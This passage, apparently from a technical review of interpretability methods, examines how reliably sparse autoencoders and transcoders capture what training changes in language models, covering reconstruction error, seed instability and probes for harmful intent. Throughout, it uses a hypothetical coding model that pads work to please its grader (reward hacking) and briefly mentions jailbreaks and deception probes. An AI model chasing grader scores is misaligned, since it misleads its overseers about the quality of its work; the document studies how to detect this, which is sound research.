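In GPT-2, w₁ is 0.97, so the correction multiplies the reported error by about 33. A dictionary that explains 99.6% of the variance has a total FVU of 0.4% and should leave about 13% of the content variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan measured 14% in one set of runs. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor is about 890, and their dictionaries leave 33.0% of the content variance unexplained even though they explain 99.96% of the total variance. Across the models, the unexplained share of content variance ranged from 12% to 33%.

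These dictionaries were small, with four latents for each activation entry, and were trained on only five million tokens, so larger ones should do better. Some published scores also need little correction. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, content FVU was typically 2–5% higher than total FVU. It was about twice total FVU for Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection from Google, and about 99 times total FVU for Qwen Scope. The gap for Qwen Scope nearly vanished when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of activations with extreme values. Qwen Scope's developers had also removed extreme activations before training, but did not specify their cut-off. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, so the correction probably makes little difference to their results.

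Delisle and Tan also tried to fix this by removing the first component from the activations, training an SAE on what was left, and adding the component back afterwards. This lowered content FVU by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which would take it from 33% to about 22%, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Even with the largest component removed, FVU gives more weight to directions with more variance, so the dictionary may still miss a direction that carries half a percent of the remaining variance.

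### Dictionaries for one kind of text

Training a dictionary on a narrower range of text can also shrink the residual. O'Neill and colleagues at the company Parsed trained SAEs only on medical text, about 50 million tokens of exam questions and similar material. At every level of sparsity, these medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries for the same layer of the same models. The model also predicted text better with the medical dictionaries' reconstructions inserted. Their latents included ones for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the inner ear, while the general dictionary's latents on the same text included ones for the words "often" and "overall".

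The gain seems to come from the linear part of the error. A linear map predicted the medical dictionaries' errors less well than Gemma Scope's, which fits the idea that the medical dictionaries had filled in missing directions. But their nonlinear error, measured as a share of the activations' variance, was higher than Gemma Scope's. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear. Their measurements show that the total error is smaller, but not that the nonlinear part is. Some of the advantage is also unsurprising, since a dictionary should do best on the kind of text it was trained on.

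For a theory of motives, the text a dictionary is trained on may matter more than its overall score. O'Neill and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries trained on general text had no latent for refusing a request, while dictionaries trained on chat did. An analyst with only the general dictionary would therefore have missed a disposition that later training deliberately instils.

An analyst of the hypothetical coding model could likewise train a dictionary on programming tasks with graders, which might reveal a direction for score-chasing that a general dictionary lacks. But a motive is supposed to operate across many kinds of task. A separate dictionary trained on essays would have its own latents, and nothing would establish that a latent in one dictionary is the same unit as a latent in the other.

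### Harmful intent

The missing part might still be unimportant. Researchers can test this by choosing a property that matters and checking whether a dictionary retains it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The property they chose was harmful intent, meaning whether the user is asking for help with something harmful.

Their 4,046 training examples included both harmful and ordinary requests. Some of the harmful ones came with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get past a model's refusals, such as telling it to play a character without rules. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words. For the harder test, the researchers assembled 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training examples. They scored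 each classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

A linear probe on the raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the harder test. No single latent could match it, even on the training examples. Probes that used around 20 latents fit the familiar prompts but transferred less well to the new ones. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

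These failures are weak evidence about the residual, because a probe restricted to a few latents can fail even when the dictionary as a whole retains the information. Smith and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary linear probe on the full reconstruction x̂. On familiar prompts it scored only 0.0018 lower than the probe on raw activations. On the harder test it scored 0.048 lower with Gemma Scope and 0.039 lower with the chat-trained SAE. The reconstruction probe misranked about one pair in twenty on that test, while the probe on raw activations misranked fewer than one in a thousand.

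Smith and colleagues conclude that SAEs discard relevant information. That is the natural reading, but the probe may instead have learned a direction in x̂ that works only for familiar prompts, although a better one was available. On familiar prompts, the reconstruction separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly, so it kept much of the information. Training a probe on x̂ with examples of the new jailbreaks would help settle this, as would probing the residual on its own. If a probe could identify harmful intent under new jailbreaks from the residual alone, the dictionary would clearly be leaving out something that matters.

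Smith and colleagues also cite work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. The dictionary did help find faults in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two kinds of prompt fired on question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, and doing so also helped the linear probe.

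### Over a hundred other tasks

Harmful intent might be an unrepresentative property to test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two answers, and compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

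Their main comparison simulates choosing a method without seeing the test results. They used validation data to choose the best method for each task, first from the five standard ones alone and then with SAE probes added, and compared the test scores. With ample data, SAE probes did best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also gave no meaningful overall improvement when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

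SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use every token of a prompt instead of only the last, but the standard methods were still limited to the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the standard methods use the whole prompt too, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase. The description was accurate for every example an English-speaking analyst was likely to check. A latent for a disposition, such as "acts for the evaluator's score", could have the same limitation, firing on unit tests but not when the evaluator is a customer.

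Another latent fired on ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the dataset's labels. On those mislabelled sentences, it matched the corrected labels more often than a classifier trained on the raw activations did.

### The objection that probes test something else

In a reply to the DeepMind post, Sam Marks objected that sparse probing doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete or its concepts are crisp. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, he argued, a classifier limited to a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that a basis of "true" representations might give only a mild advantage.

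A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a true concept or because the SAEs were poor. The team also changed its mind because of other evidence, including failed attempts at other practical tasks.

Marks is right about the probes that use a few latents. "Harmful intent" may not be a short combination of the model's own concepts, and Smith and colleagues list this among their possible explanations. His objection is weaker against the probe on the full reconstruction, which could use any direction in x̂ and still did worse on new jailbreaks. That result is the best evidence in these studies that a residual can matter to something people care about, though it concerns one property in one layer.

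Linear probes also can't simply replace dictionaries, because they need labelled examples, which are hard to get for rival motives. Marks gives the example of two models that state the same correct answer, one because it believes the answer and the other because the human does. He thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where the available data cannot separate such mechanisms. Another participant doubted that this would happen often if developers put enough effort into creating the data. For the coding model, that would mean building many tasks on which helping the user and pleasing the grader lead to different code.

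The DeepMind team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority but would keep SAEs as one tool among others. It planned to turn to subjects such as model diffing, which compares a model before and after training. Later in 2025, Google still published Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries, and six of the post's eight authors co-wrote its technical report.

### When training strengthens something no latent names

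Engels and colleagues measured residuals in models whose weights stayed fixed, so their results don't show what fraction of a training change would end up in the reconstruction error. That fraction could be far larger than the ordinary FVU. In the absorption example, the reconstruction still accounted for 80% of the activation's squared length after training, but it missed the entire change.

Researchers could measure this directly. They would run the original and the trained model on the same texts and pass both sets of activations through the same frozen dictionary. If e = x − x̂ is the error, each change splits exactly in two:

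Δx = Δx̂ + Δe

The share of the change that falls in the error is then

ρ = E[Δe · Δx] / E‖Δx‖²

and the share in the reconstruction is 1 − ρ. In the absorption example, ρ is 1. The texts should include many on which the behaviour changed, because an average over ordinary text could hide a large change in a rare disposition.

ρ could be high even if training did nothing unusual, because the SAE learned to reconstruct the original model's activations and will tend to fit the trained model's less well. A second training run of the same length on harmless data would give a baseline. If ρ were 0.3 in that run and 0.7 in the run that produced score-chasing, the dictionary would be missing something specific to the score-chasing run.

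The next step would be to check whether Δe has a consistent direction across many prompts. If most of it lies along one direction, the dictionary probably lacks a latent for something that training changed, and researchers can add that direction to the original model's activations to see whether score-chasing appears. If the direction varies widely, the more likely cause is that the encoder works poorly on activations outside its training data.

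Researchers could then test whether the change in the error contributes to the behaviour by swapping in the old error or the old reconstruction. Suppose the trained model pads its explanations to please the grader on 60% of tasks. When researchers give its later layers the new reconstruction plus the old error, the rate falls to 20%. With the old reconstruction and the new error, it falls only to 50%. In that case, most of what training strengthened would be outside the latents.

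If later layers came to respond more strongly to a direction already in the error, this measurement would miss it, because neither x̂ nor e would change. To detect this change, researchers would have to remove the error from the trained model and see which behaviours remain. Removing the error impairs every behaviour to some degree, so the result would be informative only if score-chasing fell much more than the model's ability to write working code.

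## Disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds

Each of these tests uses one frozen dictionary, and an analyst who trained another might get different results. An SAE starts with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that when two dictionaries are trained with the same language model, text and settings but different seeds, more than half of the latents in one can lack a counterpart in the other.

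A new seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a dictionary, so a unit of selection should at least survive it.

### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no natural order. The reconstruction is a sum over latents, so shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE does, as long as each encoder row stays with its decoder column. Latent 6510 in one run therefore has no special connection to latent 6510 in another, so researchers have to match latents by their directions.

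The simplest method, maximum cosine similarity, matches each latent in one dictionary with the most similar latent in the other. Several latents can then end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose two latents from each dictionary have these cosine similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
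| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Maximum cosine similarity matches both A1 and A2 with B1. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their similarities add up to 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the other pairing. If a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, maximum cosine similarity finds two matches and the Hungarian algorithm finds one.

Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, matched latents with both methods, and the two resulting sets overlapped by about 98%.

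The usual threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, is fairly loose because it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two directions, so about half of one direction's squared length can be orthogonal to the other. But it is far above what chance would produce. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one dictionary at random before matching, and no latent reached 0.7.

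Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders, and count a latent as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a measure of this kind alongside two simpler ones, the average best similarity and the fraction of latents whose best similarity exceeds 0.7. These measures can differ quite a bit for the same two dictionaries.

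### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose first trained two TopK dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. (A feedforward layer processes each token separately.) They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, but the dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

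They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia layer. With nine runs in total, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero.

Agreement between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and those with more active latents per token, and rose with longer training. Agreement was higher for dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that GPT-2 dictionaries shared over 90% of their latents, but those dictionaries were smaller and did not use TopK.

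Paulo and Belrose (ICLR 2026) attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in the SAE's loss, which are solutions that no small change can improve. They suspect that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes this worse. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, because longer training and fewer active latents increase both absorption and agreement between seeds.

According to Google DeepMind, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Agreement among these SAEs may therefore overstate how well independently trained ones would agree.

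A latent can have a good description and still not reappear when the dictionary is trained with another seed. One latent in the Pythia dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description was right 86.5% of the time about whether a passage activated the latent. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague description about characters inside longer words. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well.

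So an analyst who found a grading latent in a dictionary like this one would have perhaps a 50% chance of finding it again in one trained with a new seed, even if the latent's description was accurate.

### Stable and unstable latents in GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability separately for each latent. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, and counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match for a given latent. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. By this definition, 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable, which leaves 38% in between. (Another table in the same paper lists 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size, so differences of a few percentage points probably mean little.)

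As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the SAE's training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

These results look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies measured different things. The closest equivalent to their 42% and 30% is the average rate at which a GPT-2 latent reappeared in another run, about 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoders to match. The GPT-2 dictionaries were half the size of the Pythia ones and an eighth the size of the Llama ones. They also described the model's main activations at a layer, not the output of a feedforward layer.

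The 9.8% and the 35% aren't equivalent either. A latent that reappears in 10% of runs is not unstable by Gerasimov's definition, but it has a 43% chance of being absent from all eight other runs in a set of nine.

The figures also vary widely within the newer study, so a figure from one layer may not apply to another. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 21.9% in an earlier layer of GPT-2. Using four times as many latents lowered the GPT-2 figure to 8.8% but raised the share in one layer of Pythia-160M from 6.2% to 46.8%.

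Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable latents matter by setting groups of latents to zero. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and raised the model's next-token loss only modestly. Removing the smaller number of stable latents worsened both measures much more.

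Many unstable latents seem to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively.

The parts that differ between runs are mostly minor, so they should not much hinder understanding how GPT-2 handles ordinary text. But the masking tests, like the increase in loss from splicing in reconstructions, average over ordinary text and could miss a rare disposition that matters to a theory of motives.

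L1 dictionaries were far more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately. With about 62 active latents per token, only 0.3% of their latents were unstable and 81.0% were stable, but they left 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents. An analyst who chooses an L1 dictionary for its stability may therefore leave more of what training changed in the residual. JumpReLU offered a better compromise. With 93 active latents, it explained as much variance as TopK did with 80, and 3.8% of its latents were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK.

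### Different latents in the same subspace

When a latent fails to reappear, the new dictionary may have missed its direction altogether, or it may describe the same region of activation space with different directions. Suppose two runs each learn three latents for the same part of the space, with these decoder directions:

run 1: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

run 2: (⅔, −⅓, ⅔), (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔)

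In each run, the three directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and both sets span the same three-dimensional subspace. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction from run 1 and one from run 2 is 0.67, so by the usual rule none of the latents from run 1 reappears in run 2.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. They computed the main axes along which the unstable latents' decoder directions vary in one run, and could use them to approximate the unstable directions in other runs accurately. The unstable directions also had a lower effective rank, which is a rough count of the dimensions they occupy. It was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for equally large sets of stable directions.

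An artificial example shows how a shared subspace can make latents unstable. It used 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane (rank 2). Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly every time. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, though the subspaces they spanned were clearly more similar across runs than chance would predict. With 20 features in two dimensions, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well.

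Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one mechanism that can produce unstable latents and acknowledge that it may not explain all of them. The subspace in GPT-2 is also very large, with about 450 to 500 dimensions if its effective rank is taken as a dimension count. A random change to an activation would put around 60% of its squared length in a subspace of that size, so we would learn very little from finding that training changed something there. A claim about a disposition would need a much smaller subspace, more like the plane in the artificial example.

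Some of the latents that reappear may be false matches, because in a shared subspace with many similar directions, a latent might reach the 0.7 threshold by lying close to an unrelated one. Lim and colleagues checked this in Pythia-70M by correlating the latents' activations. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for a latent and its second-best match. Most of the matches therefore seem genuine, although the researchers didn't test whether matched latents have the same effect on the model.

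Lim and colleagues could also predict from a single run which latents would reappear. The best predictor was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable. A classifier that combined this similarity with five other simple statistics ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time. An analyst could use such a classifier to estimate roughly whether a grading latent would reappear under a new seed.

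### Whether better dictionaries would agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that much of the disagreement is avoidable and that researchers should routinely report it. They measure consistency by pairing the latents of two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm and averaging the pairs' cosine similarities. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

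Similarity varied widely around that average. About 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58, and the two latents in such a pair usually had quite different descriptions. Consistency also depended strongly on how often latents fire: average similarity was 0.51 in the rarest group and 0.96 in the most frequent. This makes it harder to find a disposition that shows up only occasionally.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Two TopK dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly, both encoders recover the correct latent values, and the data contain a rich enough set of combinations. Real dictionaries have reconstruction error, and nobody can check the condition on the data directly, so they treat their results on language models as empirical evidence rather than a guarantee.

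Their experiments on artificial data show that two runs can learn different directions even when both are largely right. They trained dictionaries of 160 latents on data built from 80 features. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to the directions from other runs. Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

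The studies disagree about which design is most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK above standard L1 dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose find the reverse, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. Song and colleagues chose the most consistent settings they could find for each design, and their L1 dictionaries had many rarely active latents that lowered the average. The studies also differ in models, layers and measures, so it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflict.

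Even complete agreement on decoder directions would not be enough. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish a stable dictionary from stable codes, the values that the latents take on each activation. Suppose two SAEs both have the decoder directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2. The activation (2,1) can be written in two ways:

(2,1) = 2 × (1,0) + 1 × (0,1)

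(2,1) = 1 × (1,0) + 1.41 × (1,1)/√2

Both are exact and use two latents. One encoder could learn the first decomposition and the other the second, so the two SAEs would activate different latents despite having identical dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues prove that such ambiguity can arise no matter how stable the dictionary is.

They also found that, in Pythia-160M, decoder directions were much more stable across runs than the sets of active latents. The matched decoder directions of their TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) was only 0.40. With 40 active latents per token, two runs had about 23 in common. Analysts usually describe the effects of training in terms of latent values, so the overlap is the more relevant figure for them.

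Allowing latents to take negative values raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 latents out of 40, but slightly increased reconstruction error. Combining a more powerful encoder with a penalty on overlap between latents that are active together made the codes almost identical on the simpler of two artificial datasets. On Pythia, the same combination had the lowest reconstruction error, but its overlap fell to 0.38.

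### Concepts that have no unique set of directions

Some disagreement may be unavoidable because of how models represent certain concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values vary continuously or form a cycle, such as temperature and the days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved surface or line, called a manifold. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions gradually too, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

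An SAE has only straight directions, so it tends to cover a curve in pieces, with each latent responding to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues observed this for calendar years, where some latents fired on years with a particular last digit and others tracked the decade. A curve can be divided in many ways. For the time of day, one run might centre its latents on noon and another on midnight, and both could reconstruct the cycle equally well. Bhalla and colleagues therefore expect different seeds to give different but equally valid dictionaries.

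Their results for Llama support the premise that latents cover curves in pieces more directly than they support the conclusion about seeds. Curves also may not explain most of the instability in GPT-2, where many unstable latents respond to fragments of words.

The hypothetical coding model's concern for its score might still be a case of this kind. It could vary by degree and with the type of evaluator, so that no single direction captures it and an analyst would need to find the whole group of latents that covers it. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity between decoder directions did not recover the known groups they tested, because latents for neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions. Looking at which latents fire together, and which rarely fire together, worked better. Families of latents defined by similarity, like those proposed for split features,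 could therefore leave out latents that belong in them.

### Making dictionaries more stable

Several methods try to reduce the number of equally good solutions an SAE can reach. Archetypal SAEs build each decoder direction from examples in the data. Their developers reported improved stability on vision models, but Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with them on text. Ordered SAEs give the latents a fixed order by requiring the first few to reconstruct the activation, then progressively longer prefixes of the list. Their developers also reported better agreement between runs.

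Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design, HierarchicalTopK, which is trained to reconstruct the activation well at several levels of sparsity. 2.8% of its latents were unstable, compared with 9.8% for ordinary TopK, but it left more of the variance unexplained (12.4%, compared with 10.8%).

They avoided this trade-off by pooling the latents from several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly training the resulting dictionary on about 2 million tokens. The pooled dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. Its average description score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, and its score for predicting labelled concepts from a single latent rose from 0.656 to 0.673. It did slightly worse on two tests that remove the latents for a concept.

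During the brief extra training, some of the pooled latents became less likely to reappear in other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction and are not just noise. Pooling also favours latents that most runs find, so it could discard a latent for a rare disposition that only a few runs captured.

### A control with an untrained model

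Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether stability reflects only the SAE's training method, in which case stable latents would appear even in a model that had learned nothing. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of matching thresholds, and most latents were unstable. With the trained GPT-2, a large stable group remained.

Description scores did not provide the same warning, because SAEs trained on the random model could still score highly. A latent can respond to a recognisable pattern in the text even if the model has learned nothing about it. Stability is therefore a useful addition to description scores, and it is good evidence that many stable latents depend on something GPT-2 learned.

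### What survives a change of seed

Disagreement between seeds comes from the dictionaries, since the language model has the same weights each time. It doesn't show that the model lacks stable dispositions, but it does undermine a claim that training the model strengthened one particular latent.

A claim about a subspace can hold across seeds even when the dictionaries disagree about individual features. In the three-dimensional example, suppose training moves an activation from (3,3,3) to (4,3,3), and all three latents are active in both runs. The latents in run 1 change from 3, 3 and 3 to 4, 3 and 3, so an analyst using that run would report that training strengthened one feature. The latents in run 2 change from 3, 3 and 3 to 3.67, 3.67 and 2.67, so a colleague using that run would report that training strengthened two features and weakened a third. But if each multiplies every latent's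 change by its decoder direction and adds the results, both get the same movement, (1,0,0). They could then test whether steering the original model along that direction increases score-chasing.

For this to count as evidence about a disposition, the subspace has to be small and reappear across runs. It should also contain more of the change than random subspaces of the same size. An analyst could train several dictionaries on the original model and repeat the comparison with each. Latents that researchers have linked to misaligned personas would be natural candidates for this test. Ideally, the analyst would also vary the order of the training text. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept it the same, which may have made their dictionaries agree more than fully independent ones would.

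A latent that reappears with every seed may still be the wrong unit. All the runs minimise the same loss, so absorption could give every run the same latent for "short", one that also includes the "starts with S" direction.

Stability also doesn't show that training acts on the latent. The two hypothetical coding models with different kernels had the same activations after the first round of training, so dictionaries trained on them would contain the same, equally stable latents. Revealing the difference would require training the language models further, not training more dictionaries.

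## Transcoders and decompositions of the weights

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, and its loss doesn't measure how the model uses them afterward. Splitting, absorption, reconstruction error and seed dependence may all come from this choice of target. A transcoder is trained to imitate what a layer does to its input, and parameter decomposition, a newer method, divides up the weights themselves. Both methods produce units that are closer to what training changes, so these problems might be less severe.

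### A connection between two latents

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) wanted to trace how a latent in one layer affects a latent in a later one. This is hard with SAEs because the effect passes through the neurons of a feedforward layer, and their response depends on everything else in the input. An analyst might find that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent in one prompt, without learning whether it does so in other prompts or whether English surnames would do the same.

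Replacing the layer with a transcoder turns the effect into a product of two numbers. A language model keeps a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Suppose latent i in layer 3 has the value 3. It adds 3dᵢ to the stream, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. That term is still part of the sum at layer 5, where latent j reads the stream with its encoder row wⱼ. Ignoring normalisation, latent j receives

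3 × (dᵢ · wⱼ)

from latent i. If the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. If everything else in the stream, together with the offset, contributes −0.5, latent j has the value 0.7. The 3 changes from prompt to prompt, but the 0.4 is the same for every prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues derived a similar formula for connections that run through attention.

The 0.4 is lasting, as a disposition has to be, but it is computed from dᵢ and wⱼ, which belong to the transcoders, just as an SAE's encoder and decoder belong to the SAE. To see whether training the model strengthens the link, the analyst would have to train new transcoders, which might not contain the same latents. Connections through attention are a partial exception, because their formula includes the model's own attention weights.

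### Splitting, absorption and error in transcoders

Transcoder latents also split. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents on a small language model. Nearly all the latents were in use at both sizes, and a comparison of directions confirmed that the larger dictionaries mostly split existing latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report neither splitting nor absorption in their transcoders by default, though some changes to the training method can induce both. They mention this in passing, without giving an absorption rate.

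Researchers don't seem to have run the spelling tests for absorption on transcoders. In theory, training favors absorption here too, because a child's latent can write the layer's output for both parent and child, which saves one active latent.

Shi and colleagues point out that published comparisons of sparsity and accuracy give conflicting results on whether transcoders or SAEs are better. In models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs at combining sparsity with a small increase in next-token loss. They also examined 50 latents of each kind blind, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

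A skip transcoder adds a second path from the layer's input to its output:

ŷ = W_dec f + W_skip x + b

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this design gives a better trade-off between readable latents and next-token loss than SAEs do. However, the skip path has no latents, so if part of a model's response to graders is a linear function of the layer's input, W_skip can carry that part. An analyst would then see low reconstruction error but no latent for it.

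Low error also doesn't mean that the transcoder works the way the layer does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) relays this warning from Chris Olah of Anthropic, along with a proposed remedy, which is to penalize differences between the derivatives of the layer and those of the transcoder. Suppose a layer doubles its input, and the input is almost always 1. A latent that computes 4 × ReLU(x − 0.5) returns the correct output, 2. But if the input rises to 1.1, the layer returns 2.2 and the latent returns 2.4.

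This matters for claims about training because backpropagation multiplies gradients by the layer's derivative. The real layer multiplies the gradient by 2, whereas the transcoder would multiply it by 4. An analyst who used the transcoder to estimate how strongly training acts on earlier layers would overestimate it by a factor of two, even though the transcoder had no error on ordinary text.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a related weakness when they replaced all four feedforward layers of their model at once with transcoders trained to match the model's final output. One set trained on the original activations raised the next-token loss by only 0.18 when each transcoder read those activations. Sets trained this way raised the loss by about 3 when each transcoder read activations altered by the earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on the altered activations failed when they read the original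 ones, because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which the original layers don't need to do.

### Seeds and neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed. They counted a latent as reappearing if its encoder and decoder similarities to a single latent in the other run were both above 0.7.

| Latents in each transcoder | Reappear with another seed | Of these, copies of neurons | Share of activations from latents that reappear |
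|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Only about 30% of latents reappeared in the smallest transcoders, and about 2% in the largest. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs for Llama 3 8B, which had about 131,000 latents, shared 30% of their latents. The models and layers differ, but these figures are not evidence that transcoders are more stable than SAEs.

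Except in the largest transcoders, most of the latents that did reappear were copies of neurons. A copy is a latent whose encoder matches one neuron's input weights and whose decoder matches the same neuron's output weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units, which gives 20,480 units for this layer. Copies also accounted for nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's derivatives and the layer's. In a transcoder from Google's Gemma Scope 2, the similarity between the two tables of derivatives was about 0.3, and it was just as high with the neuron copies alone but only about 0.05 with all the other latents.

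Some of the other latents had hardly been trained. In one TopK run, their encoders had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions. But with a JumpReLU design, most active latents had moved well away from their starting points, and many that were not neuron copies still reappeared across seeds. The finding therefore depends partly on the training method.

When the encoders started at neuron directions, 92% of latents had an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% otherwise. Training reached the same loss in both cases. Two transcoders can therefore imitate a layer equally well with very different units.

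Neurons are an obvious alternative. They are part of the model, so they don't depend on a dictionary's training seed, and gradient descent changes their weights directly. In a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron copies lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. But neurons respond to several unrelated things at lower activations, so one neuron may combine things that training can change separately. They also miss some specific concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent fired most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did.

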